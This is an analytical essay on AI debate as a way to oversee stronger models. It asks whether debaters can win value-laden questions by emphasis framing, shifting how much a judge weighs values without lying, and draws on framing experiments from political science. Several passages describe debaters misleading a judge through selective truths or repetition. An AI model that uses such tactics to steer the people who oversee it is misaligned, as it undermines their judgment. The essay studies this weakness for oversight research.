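# Emphasis framing and the weighting of a judge's values in AI debate

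## Three things a debater can do with a judge's values

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people who check their work. Two AI models argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Most experiments use questions of fact, but people also ask AI systems questions such as whether a town should stop building on the fields around it. The answer to that question depends on how one ranks open countryside against affordable homes. A debater can win a debate on such a question without telling the judge anything new, by making one of the judge's existing values count for more. Political scientists call this emphasis framing. An observer can easily confuse it with an ordinary appeal to what the judge already cares about, or with a lasting change in what the judge cares about.

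### The debate protocol and the hope behind it

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two debaters see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge reads everything and decides who won, following a plain instruction, for example that the winner is "the agent who said the most useful true thing." Developers would train a model by having two copies of it play the game repeatedly, much as Go programs learn by playing themselves. After training, the model can give its answer without holding a debate.

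The hope is that judging a debate is easier than answering the question directly. A novice cannot find the best move in Go, but can count the score once two strong players have finished, and the score is some evidence of which side had the better position at the start. Irving and colleagues formalized the idea using complexity theory. A judge who can only run fast computations can settle the problems in the class NP by checking one proposed answer at a time, and every problem in the class PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. They stress that this is an analogy, and for real debates they rely on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

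In their holiday example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each reply adds a fact the judge lacked, and the debate ends when neither side expects to change the judge's mind again. The judge then uses these facts to rank the two places, and the example takes that ranking for granted.

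Some evidence supports the hope that debate helps judges answer questions of fact. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and asked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer with no opponent. Results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

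### Why questions of value strain that hope

The answer to a value question depends on how somebody ranks competing values, so there is no answer key to score a judge against, and percentages like those above have no meaning. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes the general problem. Developers want debate for problems where they have no other source of truth, since if they had one they would train on it directly, but without one they cannot measure whether a debate reached the right answer. The paper proposes starting with simple domains where the experimenter knows the answer and working up to value-laden questions later. That is sensible, but success in the simple domains does not establish that the same judges can be trusted with value-laden questions.

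Irving and colleagues wrote that one can easily believe in debate for telling cats from dogs and be sceptical of it for complex moral questions. They also wondered whether people could be argued out of moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. That worry assumes there is a right answer that the judge is missing. Emphasis raises a different worry, which applies even if the judge's values are respectable and both debaters are scrupulous about facts. If nobody has lied, the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie gives no protection.

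The one experiment in the 2018 proposal shows how much a debater can do with selection alone. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of the image, three chosen by each debater. Neither debater could lie about a pixel. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were random, and the honest side won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them. In the remaining cases, roughly a ninth, a debater arguing for the wrong digit won by choosing which true pixels to show. Passing off a 5 as an 8 was particularly easy. The researchers could count these failures because they knew what every image showed. A debater who dwells on open space in an argument about town planning also selects from true things, but nobody has a correct answer to check the judge's decision against.

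The formal theory of debate has the same problem. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) sets out the usual assumption that our true preferences are a function that assigns an answer to each question, and that this function is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. The judge is then a fixed checking procedure, and the debaters' moves lead it towards an answer that already existed. This is a reasonable idealisation for a question of fact, or for a holiday-maker with firm tastes, but it is less reasonable when the judge has to weigh two values they have never had to trade off before. If the weights depend partly on what the debaters choose to talk about, the debate helps to produce the preference it was supposed to uncover. The judge's instruction also becomes slightly less fixed, since which true thing is most useful depends on what the judge thinks matters.

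Developers cannot avoid this problem by limiting debate to factual questions. Many of the tasks they care about have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes, so a person still has to judge.

### Using the judge's values, reweighting them, changing them

The most ordinary thing a debater can do is use the judge's values at their existing weights. In a second version of the holiday debate in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, one side objects that Bali is far too hot and the other replies, "You prefer too hot to too cold." That reply appeals to a preference the judge already holds. The passport objection also relies on the judge's existing values. It gives the judge a new belief about the case, which matters because the judge already wants a holiday that can actually happen.

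A debater can also use the judge's values by choosing which side to argue. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded where each of four language models stood on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinion questions. They then described to the model a judge whose character went against its stance, and let it pick a side. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution faced a vindictive judge who favored vigilante justice. The models tended to pick the side that suited the judge. In the debates themselves, however, the researchers told the judge to stay objective, and the models were more persuasive when they defended their original stance, so the study doesn't show that choosing the side that suits the judge makes a debater more persuasive.

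Reweighting is less familiar. A judge's standing weight for a value is how much it counts for the judge across cases and over time, and its case weight is how much it counts in the decision at hand. Carro and colleagues found something like standing weights in the models they tested. When a dilemma set obeying the law against keeping a promise, the models consistently put the law first. People have such habits too, and depart from them for good reasons. Somebody who usually puts housing ahead of scenery may put scenery first when the last meadow in the district is at stake. A debater who reweights brings about this kind of departure. The judge ends the debate with the same values and the same beliefs about the case, but one of those values now counts for more in the decision. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) found that AI-generated debates appeal to a broad range of values, so debaters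 have material to work with.

In value change, the judge adopts a new value or gives an old one a lasting new weight, and so decides later cases differently. During the debate, this can look exactly like reweighting. Only the judge's later decisions on other matters could distinguish the two.

A common idea in the study of politics is that people differ in how they weigh values, not only in which facts they believe. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* cites an argument by Graham and colleagues that political views differ because people place different weights on the same fundamental moral considerations, and suggests that this kind of analysis could help predict which moral disagreements would remain however much people reflected. If differences in weights do explain political differences, a debater who can shift a judge's weights can change the judge's political view without changing their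 beliefs about any disputed fact.

### Emphasis frames and equivalency frames

*The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of framing. An equivalency frame is one of two logically equivalent wordings of the same facts, such as 95% employment and 5% unemployment. The best-known example is Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease that will kill 600 people. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% of respondents chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over a gamble with the same expected result. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble. An emphasis frame is a message that stresses some relevant considerations over others. For example, people judge a Ku Klux Klan rally differently depending on whether it is presented as a matter of free speech or of public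 safety. These are separate, real considerations, and somebody could reasonably care about either. A preference that changes between equivalent wordings is hard to defend, but it is much less clear what, if anything, is wrong with a judge who responds to emphasis. Whether emphasis framing is persuasion or manipulation is disputed.

### A weighted sum

The simplest model of a judge's decision is a weighted sum. Each option gets a score for how well it serves each value, the judge multiplies each score by that value's case weight, and the total decides:

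score = sum of (case weight × how well the option serves that value)

The judge supports the option if the total is positive and opposes it if the total is negative. The case weights add up to 1.

Suppose a judge who cares about open space and the cost of housing has to rule on a proposed limit to urban growth. The judge believes the limit would help open space, which scores +2, but raise housing costs, which scores −3. If each value has a weight of 0.5, the total is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5, and the judge opposes the limit. A debater then talks at length about open space, saying only true things that the judge already knew. The scores stay the same, but the weight on open space rises to 0.65, which leaves 0.35 for housing costs. The total becomes 0.65 × 2 + 0.35 × (−3) = +0.25, and the judge supports the limit.

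With a weight of w on open space, the total is 2w − 3(1 − w), or 5w − 3, which is zero when w is 0.6. The judge says no below that weight and yes above it. So the same speech can change one judge's decision but not another's. A judge who started at 0.58 needs only a small shift to say yes, while one who started at 0.2 will still say no after a shift twice as large as the one in the example. The debater also doesn't have to argue against affordable housing, because the weights sum to one and raising the weight on open space lowers the weight on housing costs.

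Reweighting also has a limit. If a proposal were good for both open space and housing costs, no choice of weights could make the total negative. Emphasis can decide a case only when the judge's own values conflict, as they do in most hard value questions.

Now suppose that the debater leaves the weights alone and argues about the facts. The growth limit, the debater says, comes with permission to build more densely in the centre, so it would push up housing costs only half as much as the judge feared. The judge accepts this, and the score for housing costs moves from −3 to −1.5. At equal weights the total is 1 − 0.75 = +0.25. That is the same verdict as before, by the same margin. Smaller doses of both will do it as well, even where neither would be enough alone:

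| What the debater changed | Weight on open space | Weight on housing costs | Score for open space | Score for housing costs | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | +2 | −3 | −0.50 | Oppose |
| The weights | 0.65 | 0.35 | +2 | −3 | +0.25 | Support |
| A belief about housing costs | 0.50 | 0.50 | +2 | −1.5 | +0.25 | Support |
| The weights, a little | 0.55 | 0.45 | +2 | −3 | −0.25 | Oppose |
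| The belief, a little | 0.50 | 0.50 | +2 | −2.25 | −0.125 | Oppose |
| Both, a little | 0.55 | 0.45 | +2 | −2.25 | +0.09 | Support |

So nobody can tell from the verdict which route the debater took. A lasting change of values would fit the second row just as well, if the judge kept giving open space a weight of 0.65 in every later case.

The route matters because the protocol treats the two quantities differently. If a claim about housing costs is false, an opponent can attack it using rents and building permits, and the debate can narrow to a point that the judge is able to check. Irving and colleagues expected debates to handle many considerations at once this way. One debater summarizes the evidence, the other challenges any part of the summary, and they zoom in until a single consideration is left. They wrote that the procedure works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple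 operation like addition, but they were unsure about it otherwise. The growth-limit example uses only addition, and there is still a gap. An opponent who challenges the −3 can narrow the argument to a fact, but one who challenges the 0.65 can't, because the only evidence about the judge's weight is the judge, whom both sides have been trying to influence since the opening statement. Zooming in may even make this worse, because the debate's last and most detailed exchanges are then about one consideration, which probably affects how much the judge weighs it at least sometimes.

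Real judges don't always fit the model. Some treat a value as an absolute constraint, which no weight can express. Others find two options too different to compare. Irving and colleagues allowed for this in the holiday debate, where Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too dissimilar for a confident answer, and they wanted judges to reward a debater who makes that case well. A vivid speech about a threatened meadow might also raise both the weight a judge gives open space and the judge's estimate of how much good the limit would do. The model is still useful because it separates what the judge believes from how much each belief counts, which a verdict alone does not.

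It also explains a result that would otherwise look like a failure of framing. Druckman describes work by Kinder and Sanders on how white Americans judged affirmative action. Some heard it described as an undeserved advantage and others as reverse discrimination, and both groups opposed it. But under the first description their opposition rested largely on racial considerations, including prejudice, and under the second on what they thought they and their group stood to lose. The framing considerably changed what counted in the decision, which a tally of verdicts alone would have missed.

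## What emphasis changes in the judge: accessibility, importance or belief

The weighted sum represents the effect of emphasis as a shift in case weights. It does not specify what changes in a person's mind when a weight goes up, and political psychologists have disagreed about that since the 1990s.

### Three routes from emphasis to verdict

Suppose a debater talks at length about open space to a judge who is deciding on the growth limit. The speech might bring open space to mind, so that the judge considers it when they otherwise would not have. Or the judge might have had open space in mind all along, but now think it should count for more in this case. The judge might also have learned something, such as that the fields in question are the last ones within walking distance of the town.

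*More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance* (Slothuus, 2008) distinguishes three routes for framing effects: accessibility, importance change and content change. The first two change the weight a value gets in the judge's sum. Content change alters the score on a value, or brings in a value that the judge hadn't thought the case involved. The two ways of changing a weight differ in whether the judge would stand by the result. A judge moved by accessibility has in effect overlooked something, so a list of the relevant considerations might restore the old weights, whereas a judge moved by importance could read the same list and keep the new ones.

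Kinder and Sanders favoured accessibility, describing frames as bringing some ingredients of an opinion forward while pushing others aside. That fits a common picture of public opinion, in which people hold many loosely connected considerations and answer a question from whichever ones come to mind. Thomas Nelson and several co-authors argued instead that a frame makes some of the considerations already in mind seem more relevant to the issue than others.

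Ordinary persuasion works by changing beliefs, so researchers disagree about whether a message that does this counts as framing. Nelson and Willey (2001) thought it did not. If frames supply new information, they asked, "how are they any different from conventional persuasive messages"? Slothuus answers with the example of a news story that presents a Ku Klux Klan rally as a threat to public order. The story makes the risk of violence seem more relevant to viewers who already know about it, and gives a new reason to viewers who have never connected rallies with disorder. Since the same frame can have either effect, he thinks researchers should find out by experiment how it affects people instead of excluding belief change by definition.

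Both sides have a point, and both views are useful for AI debate. A debater who wins by informing the judge has not reweighted the judge's values, however long the speech dwells on one of them. But if Slothuus is right about the rally, nobody can tell from the transcript alone whether a speech informs the judge or reweights the judge's values, because that depends on what the judge knew beforehand.

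### Available, accessible, applicable

Dennis Chong and James Druckman, who also ran experiments on competing frames, set out a theory in 2007 that arranges these ingredients as steps. To affect the judge's decision, a consideration must first be available, meaning that the judge has it stored in memory and understands it. An appeal to free speech will not move someone who doesn't know what free speech is. The consideration must then be accessible, meaning that it comes to mind when the judge decides. This is more likely if the judge has heard about it recently or often.

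The last step is applicability, in which a judge who deliberates asks whether a consideration that has come to mind bears on the case, and how strongly. The mention of a Klan rally might bring public order to mind, but the judge might still set it aside on learning that the rally will take place in an empty field surrounded by police. According to Chong and Druckman, people take this step when they are motivated to think the matter through, or when they hear opposing frames and have to choose between them. Otherwise they tend to use whatever the frame has brought to mind.

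The three routes fit these steps fairly well. A new belief makes a new consideration available, accessibility is the middle step, and perceived importance changes when the judge considers applicability. So the accessibility account might be right about inattentive listeners, who would be moved by what comes to mind, and the importance account about careful ones, who would be moved by what seems to matter. However, Slothuus points out that when Chong and Druckman revived the idea that accessibility alone moves some people, they did not test it directly.

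If the theory is correct, the judge in an AI debate should mostly be a careful listener, because the judge is instructed to deliberate and hears a rival frame from an opponent. Emphasis would then have to work by making a consideration seem important, since merely mentioning it would not be enough. The theory does not settle whether a judge moved in this way has responded to a reason.

### Two news stories about a Klan rally

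Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) ran the best-known test of accessibility against importance in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*. They showed each participant one of two local news stories about a Klan rally, which treated the rally either as a free speech issue or as a disruption of public order. Participants who watched the free speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan.

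The researchers then tested how the stories affected tolerance. They measured accessibility by response times, because people should respond faster to words connected with an idea that a news story has brought to mind. If the stories worked through accessibility, viewers of the free speech story should have responded relatively quickly to free speech words, and viewers of the public order story to public order words. But the relative accessibility of the two concepts did not differ between the groups. The perceived importance of public order did differ, and the data indicated that the stories affected tolerance by changing it. A second experiment presented the frames through a simulated electronic news service and produced the same pattern.

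This closely fits the idea of reweighting. Viewers of the two stories could bring free speech and public order to mind equally well, but they differed on how much public order should count. The effect came through public order and not free speech, which matters little because lowering one weight raises the other.

The response-time result is weaker evidence than the importance result because it is a null finding. Almost any story about a Klan rally probably brings both free speech and disorder to mind, so a frame would do little to make either more accessible. Accessibility might matter more on an issue where one of the values is easy to forget. Still, Slothuus cites two later attempts, by Nelson and Willey and by de Vreese, that also failed to support accessibility as the way frames work, and he notes that researchers had proposed the idea more often than they had tested it.

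Nelson and Oxley (1999) made the other comparison, between importance and belief content, using path analysis, a set of linked regressions that traces how a message might affect an opinion through an intermediate state. They found support for importance as the route, as did further studies on issues such as adoption and doctor-assisted suicide. Nelson and Oxley did not rule out that frames also change what people believe, but they wanted to reserve the term "framing effect" for the part that works through importance. Researchers who follow that usage can easily overlook a frame's effect on beliefs.

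### A welfare bill in Denmark

Slothuus measured both routes in one experiment. He recruited 408 students at Danish folk high schools, which offer non-degree courses, usually to people between school and university. In 2002 the Danish government proposed to cap welfare benefits and reduce them after six months. The government argued this would give people an incentive to find a job, and critics argued it would make poor people poorer. Slothuus wrote a newspaper article for each frame with help from the editors of a national newspaper. A control group read an unrelated article about terrorism.

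The two articles gave the same facts about the bill, including how much money a family could lose, and each briefly reported the other side's main argument. They differed in their headlines, their opening lines and the people they quoted. One headline was "More people to be forced into jobs" and the other was "New bill creates more poverty."

Participants then rated their agreement with the proposal on a seven-point scale, which Slothuus converted to run from 0 to 1. Average support was 0.55 among readers of the jobs article, 0.36 among readers of the poverty article and 0.44 in the control group. The gap of 0.19 between the two articles is a little more than one point on the original scale. Slothuus had also asked most participants for their opinion five to fourteen days earlier, so he could measure how each person's opinion changed. Support rose from 0.44 to 0.54 among those who read the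 jobs article, fell from 0.43 to 0.38 among those who read the poverty article and hardly changed in the control group.

Many framing experiments compare two opposite frames, which adds their effects together. Slothuus also had a control group, so the effect of each frame can be measured separately. Going by his test statistics, the difference between his two articles was about 0.6 standard deviations, but the jobs article moved opinion only about 0.35 standard deviations away from the control group and the poverty article about 0.25. He used one-sided tests because he had predicted the direction of each effect. The jobs article's effect would still be significant in a stricter two-sided test, but the poverty article's would narrowly miss significance.

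The control group was not entirely neutral either, because every version of the opinion question described the cuts as a way to give people an incentive to find a job. Slothuus acknowledges this and argues that it cannot explain differences between the groups, since they all read such a question. That seems right, although the wording may have made the effect of the jobs article look smaller by giving everybody some of its message.

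After the articles, participants rated how important five considerations were to the debate on welfare benefits, and how far they accepted various explanations of why people receive them. All of these measures also run from 0 to 1:

| Measure | Jobs article | Poverty article | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance: people should have an incentive to work | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.08* |
| Importance: nobody should live in poverty | 0.86 | 0.91 | −0.05* |
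| Importance: benefits should not cost too much | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06* |
| Importance: no benefits for cheats | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Importance: a decent standard of living | 0.74 | 0.75 | −0.01 |
| Belief: recipients are themselves to blame | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.07* |
| Belief: society or bad luck is to blame | 0.51 | 0.53 | −0.02 |

An asterisk marks a difference that was statistically significant on a one-sided test. Both kinds of measure moved by similar amounts. Readers of the jobs article cared more about incentives and were more inclined to think that people on welfare could avoid being on it.

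The content of the articles makes the second finding less surprising. In the jobs article, the Minister of Employment claims that some people flatly refuse to take a job. In the poverty article, the head of a social services association claims that most recipients are keen to work but lack the skills employers want. Both are factual claims about why people are on welfare, the topic the belief questions covered. So the experiment shows that realistic messages emphasising a value tend to include factual claims too, rather than showing that emphasis alone changes beliefs. An AI debater's speeches would probably also combine the two.

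The articles also provide evidence about accessibility. Each one stated both sides' main arguments, so no reader had to recall either consideration unaided, but the emphasis still changed opinions. One article repeated its theme far more often than the other side's, so the two considerations may not have been equally accessible. Even so, including the less emphasized value was not enough to cancel the framing effect. A debate transcript is similar because it usually contains both sides' values.

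### Whose weights move

People differ in which route affects them, and Slothuus expected this to depend partly on political awareness, which he measured with six factual questions, such as whether Austria belongs to the European Union. He reasoned that highly aware people have many considerations for a frame to reweight but are wary of accepting new claims. The least aware may not take in the frame. Moderately aware people understand the message well enough to be influenced and are less practised at rejecting it than highly aware people, so the frame should be able to affect them by both routes.

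The results followed this pattern. The difference in support between the two articles was 0.31 among the moderately aware, where both importance and belief content contributed. It was 0.16 among the most aware, where only importance contributed, and 0.11 among the least aware, which was not statistically significant.

Lecheler and de Vreese, in *News framing and public opinion* (2012), tested the same two routes with 1,537 participants, several times as many as Slothuus had. They also found that frames worked through both importance and belief content, but belief content was more prominent. Political knowledge made people more susceptible to the frame through both routes. This conflicts with the Danish result, in which the frame affected the best-informed participants through importance alone.

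The larger study is more trustworthy on this point. Slothuus had only 49 people in his least aware group and 88 in his most aware group, too few to distinguish an effect of 0.11 from one of 0.16. The fact that only one effect was significant is therefore poor evidence that the groups differ. The two studies do agree that knowing more about politics doesn't protect people from emphasis framing. Choosing well-informed judges for a debate may therefore not stop a debater's choice of emphasis from swaying them. Such judges may reject false claims more often, but they also know more considerations that a debater can emphasize.

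Strong values might offer better protection. In the earlier session, before participants saw any article, Slothuus measured how they felt about economic equality. He counted people at either end of the scale as having strong values and everyone in between as having weak ones. The articles made a difference of 0.20 among people with weak values, through both routes. Among people with strong values, the difference was 0.10 and not significant.

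The threshold in the weighted sum does not explain this result. A judge with lopsided weights will not cross it after a modest shift, but Slothuus recorded opinions on a seven-point scale, which registers shifts too small to reverse a verdict. If people with strong values did move less, either their weights moved less or they took in fewer new beliefs. The idea that they move less is plausible but has modest support, because the groups are again small (67 with strong values and 92 with weak ones). It also applies only to strong values on the issue at hand. A judge with firm views on equality might have no settled view on how to weigh open space against housing.

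### Why mediation analysis cannot fully separate the routes

The claims about routes in Slothuus's experiment rest on mediation analysis, which tries to work out how much of an effect passes through some intermediate variable. Slothuus followed the standard procedure. He checked that the frame affected a supposed mediator, such as the rated importance of incentives, and that the mediator predicted opinion among people who had read the same article. Then he checked that the effect of the frame shrank once the regression took the mediators into account. In a linear model the arithmetic is simple:

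total effect = direct effect + sum over mediators of (effect of frame on mediator × effect of mediator on opinion)

In the Danish experiment, the articles had a total effect of 0.19 and a direct effect of 0.11. The seven measures of importance and belief together therefore account for 0.08, or roughly two-fifths of the total. The other three-fifths could come from accessibility, an emotional reaction, or changes in importance and belief that the survey questions did not measure.

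Even the two-fifths estimate is uncertain, because Slothuus randomly assigned the articles but could not randomly assign how important participants thought incentives were. People on the political right probably rate incentives as more important and also support benefit cuts, whichever article they read. Suppose that, for this reason alone, a one-point difference in the importance rating goes with a half-point difference in support, and that the rating itself has no influence on opinion. The jobs article raised the rating by 0.08 points, so the formula would wrongly attribute 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 points of the article's effect on support to importance.

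It is also unclear whether the change in importance came before the change in opinion. Participants reported both in the same sitting, after reading the article. Someone who had just come to support the benefit cuts might have rated incentives highly to justify the change. Slothuus did not ask about importance or beliefs in the earlier session because he worried about revealing the study's purpose. He notes that he could therefore observe differences between groups but not changes within people.

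The two routes can also affect each other. A reader who becomes convinced that many recipients refuse to work will probably think that incentives matter more, so the frame has changed a weight by changing a belief. A regression that includes both variables divides the effect between them according to how well each one predicts opinion, which depends partly on how well the researcher measured it. Noisy measurement makes a variable look less influential than it is. Slothuus measured each consideration's importance with a single question, but used several questions for each type of belief. Lecheler and de Vreese's report that belief content was more prominent than importance may describe how people respond to news, or it may partly reflect how well each set of questions measured its variable.

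An importance rating also differs from a case weight because the rating has no direction. Raising the weight on open space helps the growth limit only if the judge believes that the limit protects open space. In the Danish data, readers of the poverty article gave more importance to the principle that nobody should live in poverty, but that rating did not predict whether people supported the bill. Perhaps nearly everyone rated the principle too highly for the rating to separate supporters from opponents. Or perhaps people who cared equally about poverty disagreed about whether the bill would increase it, since a minister could argue that the bill would fight poverty by getting people into work. If the second explanation is right, a debater's emphasis always depends on some belief about what the option would do, and an opponent can challenge that belief with evidence even when they cannot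 change the weight.

A better way to detect a change in weights is to test whether the same belief influences the verdict more under one frame than under another. Kinder and Sanders took this approach in their work on affirmative action, comparing what people's opposition rested on under each description. This method does not require people to report their own weights, but it does not show whether a weight rose because the consideration came to mind more easily or because it seemed more important. To show that, an experimenter would have to manipulate the routes separately, for instance by reminding some participants of every relevant consideration before they decide and giving others the facts in advance, so that the frame gives them no new information.

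### How large the effects are

The overall size of framing effects is better established than the route by which they work. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on framing in politics. On average, frames had medium effects on attitudes and emotions (by the usual convention, about half a standard deviation) and negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were small (about a fifth of a standard deviation) in the more realistic studies in which people met competing frames. The effect in Slothuus's comparison of two opposite articles is therefore typical of the field or slightly larger.

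The analysis covers several types of framing, so its averages do not describe emphasis frames alone. It is also not obvious which kind of outcome a debate verdict most resembles. The judge has to make a decision, not just report an attitude, but acting on a changed opinion takes no extra effort beyond picking a different winner, so a verdict is closer to an attitude than to a behavior such as turning out to vote. The figure for competing frames is the most relevant because a debate always has an opponent, although an opponent who only rebuts facts may never offer a competing frame.

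Amsalem and Zoizner conclude that political elites have a limited capacity to sway citizens by framing issues, and that citizens are more competent than some scholars have assumed. That is a fair reading for a public that forms its opinions over months and from many sources, but a debate ends in a single verdict, where a small average shift can matter more. If a large group of judges is evenly split and their opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation raises support for an option from 50% to about 58%, and a shift of half a standard deviation raises it to about 69%. If only 10% of the judges supported the option at first, the smaller shift raises support only to about 14%. So framing effects of the size found in these experiments could often change the verdict on a close question, but would seldom make an unpopular answer win.

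## Whether emphasis gives the judge a reason

People often distinguish emphasis framing from argument by saying that a frame changes the listener's judgment only by directing attention, without giving a reason. The experiments on perceived importance do not settle whether that is right. A judge might rate open space as more important because a debater made a good case for it or because the debater mentioned it thirty times, and the questionnaire answers would look the same.

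### A new fact, an argument about weight, and repetition

A speech that dwells on open space may give the judge a reason by adding a new fact, such as "The town has built on a third of its fields since 2010," or by arguing that open space deserves more weight in this case, as in "We can always build the houses later, but nobody turns a housing estate back into a meadow." It may also include mere repetition, such as "So I ask you once again to think of the open space," which adds no reason.

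The fact about the fields is more relevant to the weight than to the score. Open land matters more when less of it is left, so a sensible judge who hears the figure for the first time might well raise the weight on open space from 0.5 towards 0.65. The judge can leave the score for open space at +2, because the fact does not change how much land the growth limit would protect.

The argument about the housing estate relies on a fact the judge already knows, that towns rarely demolish houses to make meadows. The debater connects this fact to how much each value should count, and the judge can examine the connection. An opponent might reply that a young family priced out of the town will not come back either. If so, both losses are hard to undo, and the argument loses most of its force. A judge who thinks this through and still gives open space more weight is reweighting the values, and is also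 responding to a reason in the ordinary way.

Repetition gives the judge nothing to examine. One reminder can still help a judge who had forgotten about the fields to use a reason they already had, but by the tenth mention the judge no longer needs reminding.

One way to tell these apart is to imagine the judge learning afterwards that a coin toss decided which value the speaker would dwell on. The town would still have lost a third of its fields, and the argument about the housing estate would be just as good. But a judge who gave open space more weight only because the speaker kept returning to it would have no reason to keep the extra weight.

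### Why most frames mix the three

Few real messages consist of bare emphasis. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a paper on language models, lists ways a text can favour one side. It defines emphasis manipulation as the "amount of space, detail, and prominence" given to some arguments, facts or groups over others. Space and prominence are bare emphasis, but a more detailed argument usually contains more facts. The list also includes burying a point in the middle of a paragraph instead of putting it at the beginning or end. This is a purer case, because moving a sentence leaves every statement in the text unchanged.

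The frames used in experiments are usually mixtures too. In *Framing and Voting*, Berk (2024) showed participants a proposal before the German parliament to tax assets above 20 million euros at 0.5% a year. The frame in favour stressed inequality. It also included the facts that the richest tenth of Germans own about 67% of the country's wealth and the poorest half about 1%, and a forecast that redistributing the revenue could almost double the poorer half's disposable wealth. The frame against stressed the economy, and included a prediction that wealthy people would move their capital abroad and that investment and jobs would suffer. Across this and several other policies, the frames had a moderate effect on attitudes and no detectable effect on how likely people were to vote for a party. The design suits Berk's question about voting, but it cannot show how much of the effect on attitudes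 came from the stress on inequality and how much from learning that half the population owns about 1% of the wealth.

The difference matters in a debate because an opponent can check the factual part and raise an objection that a judge could easily follow. A 0.5% tax on all the private wealth in Germany would raise 0.5% of the total in a year, which, by the frame's figures, is half of what the poorer half owns. The proposed tax covers only the largest fortunes, so it would raise less. Nearly doubling the poorer half's wealth would therefore take at least two years of revenue, and probably many more, unless "disposable wealth" means something much narrower than wealth.

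Political scientists have made this criticism of framing research for more than a decade. If two groups read messages with different contents, their opinions may differ because of the emphasis, the information, or both. The Danish welfare articles that Slothuus wrote had this problem too. Dietram Scheufele and Shanto Iyengar have proposed going back to equivalency frames, which are supposed to keep the facts fixed.

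Americans are much more willing to spend money on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare," and survey researchers long treated these as two names for the same thing. Gregory Huber and Celia Paris asked people which programmes each phrase covered and found that many thought the phrases covered different ones. Someone who supports spending on soup kitchens but not on cash benefits can therefore respond differently to the two phrases without being inconsistent.

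### "Information, not emphasis"

Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus have taken the criticism furthest, in "Can Citizens Be Framed? How Information, Not Emphasis, Changes Opinions," a paper they presented at the 2017 meeting of the American Political Science Association. The subtitle implies that much of what researchers have called emphasis framing is ordinary persuasion. If so, a debater who merely dwelt on open space would achieve little, and judges would have less to fear from emphasis than the framing literature suggests.

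There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this paper. Slothuus's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) still listed it as a manuscript in preparation or under review in January 2025, more than seven years after its first presentation. The wording of its conclusion has also varied. For a talk in Bergen in November 2017, Slothuus used the phrase "How Information More than Emphasis Changes Political Opinions." The difference between "not" and "more than" matters in a debate because "more than" leaves room for a small effect of bare emphasis, which could still decide a close case.

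By 2025 the subtitle had become "How Persuasive Information, Not Emphasis Framing, Changes Opinions." The strength of that conclusion depends on whether "persuasive information" includes arguments about how much each value should count. If it does, debaters could still change the judge's weights a great deal by giving reasons. If it covers only facts about the policy, the conclusion is much stronger, because it implies that the argument about the housing estate would not change the opinion of anyone who already knew that houses are permanent.

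An experimenter would have to vary the three contents of a frame one at a time to separate their effects. In the growth-limit case, one group could read only a short briefing on open space and housing costs. A second group would read the same briefing with the points about open space moved to the top and repeated at the end. A third would read the original briefing plus the fact about the lost fields, and a fourth would read the original plus the argument about the housing estate. A difference between the first two groups would be an effect of bare emphasis. Participants would need to know the facts in the briefing already, since a repeated sentence may inform a reader who missed it the first time.

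A finding of no effect would need a large sample to be convincing. Standard calculations give about 390 people per group, roughly the size of Slothuus's whole Danish experiment, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 1,570 per group for an effect half that size. The repetition would also have to be strong enough to resemble a debate, because two extra mentions in a one-page briefing are a poor model of a debater who returns to the same value in every speech.

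Researchers have also repeated framing experiments during a real political campaign and found that framing effects fade as the campaign goes on. We would expect this if frames work by informing people, since a participant who already knows the facts learns nothing from the frame. The evidence is not conclusive, because campaigns also expose people to both sides' emphasis and give them time to settle on an opinion. Still, it suggests that a judge who gets a full briefing before the debate would be harder to sway than one who learns about the case from the debaters.

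### What a choice of words tells the listener

Even an experiment with identical facts would still have a problem, because emphasis can be informative. If a friend who knows the area spends ten minutes on the fields and ten seconds on house prices, a listener can reasonably infer that the friend thinks the fields matter more.

Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) use observations like these to defend framing in general. They describe framing as a natural and unavoidable part of communication, and framing effects as "a sensible response to messages that communicate different information." Their review covers framing that ranges from a small change in grammar to a completely different message. It also discusses cognitive, emotional and social mechanisms, including what listeners infer from a speaker's choice of words.

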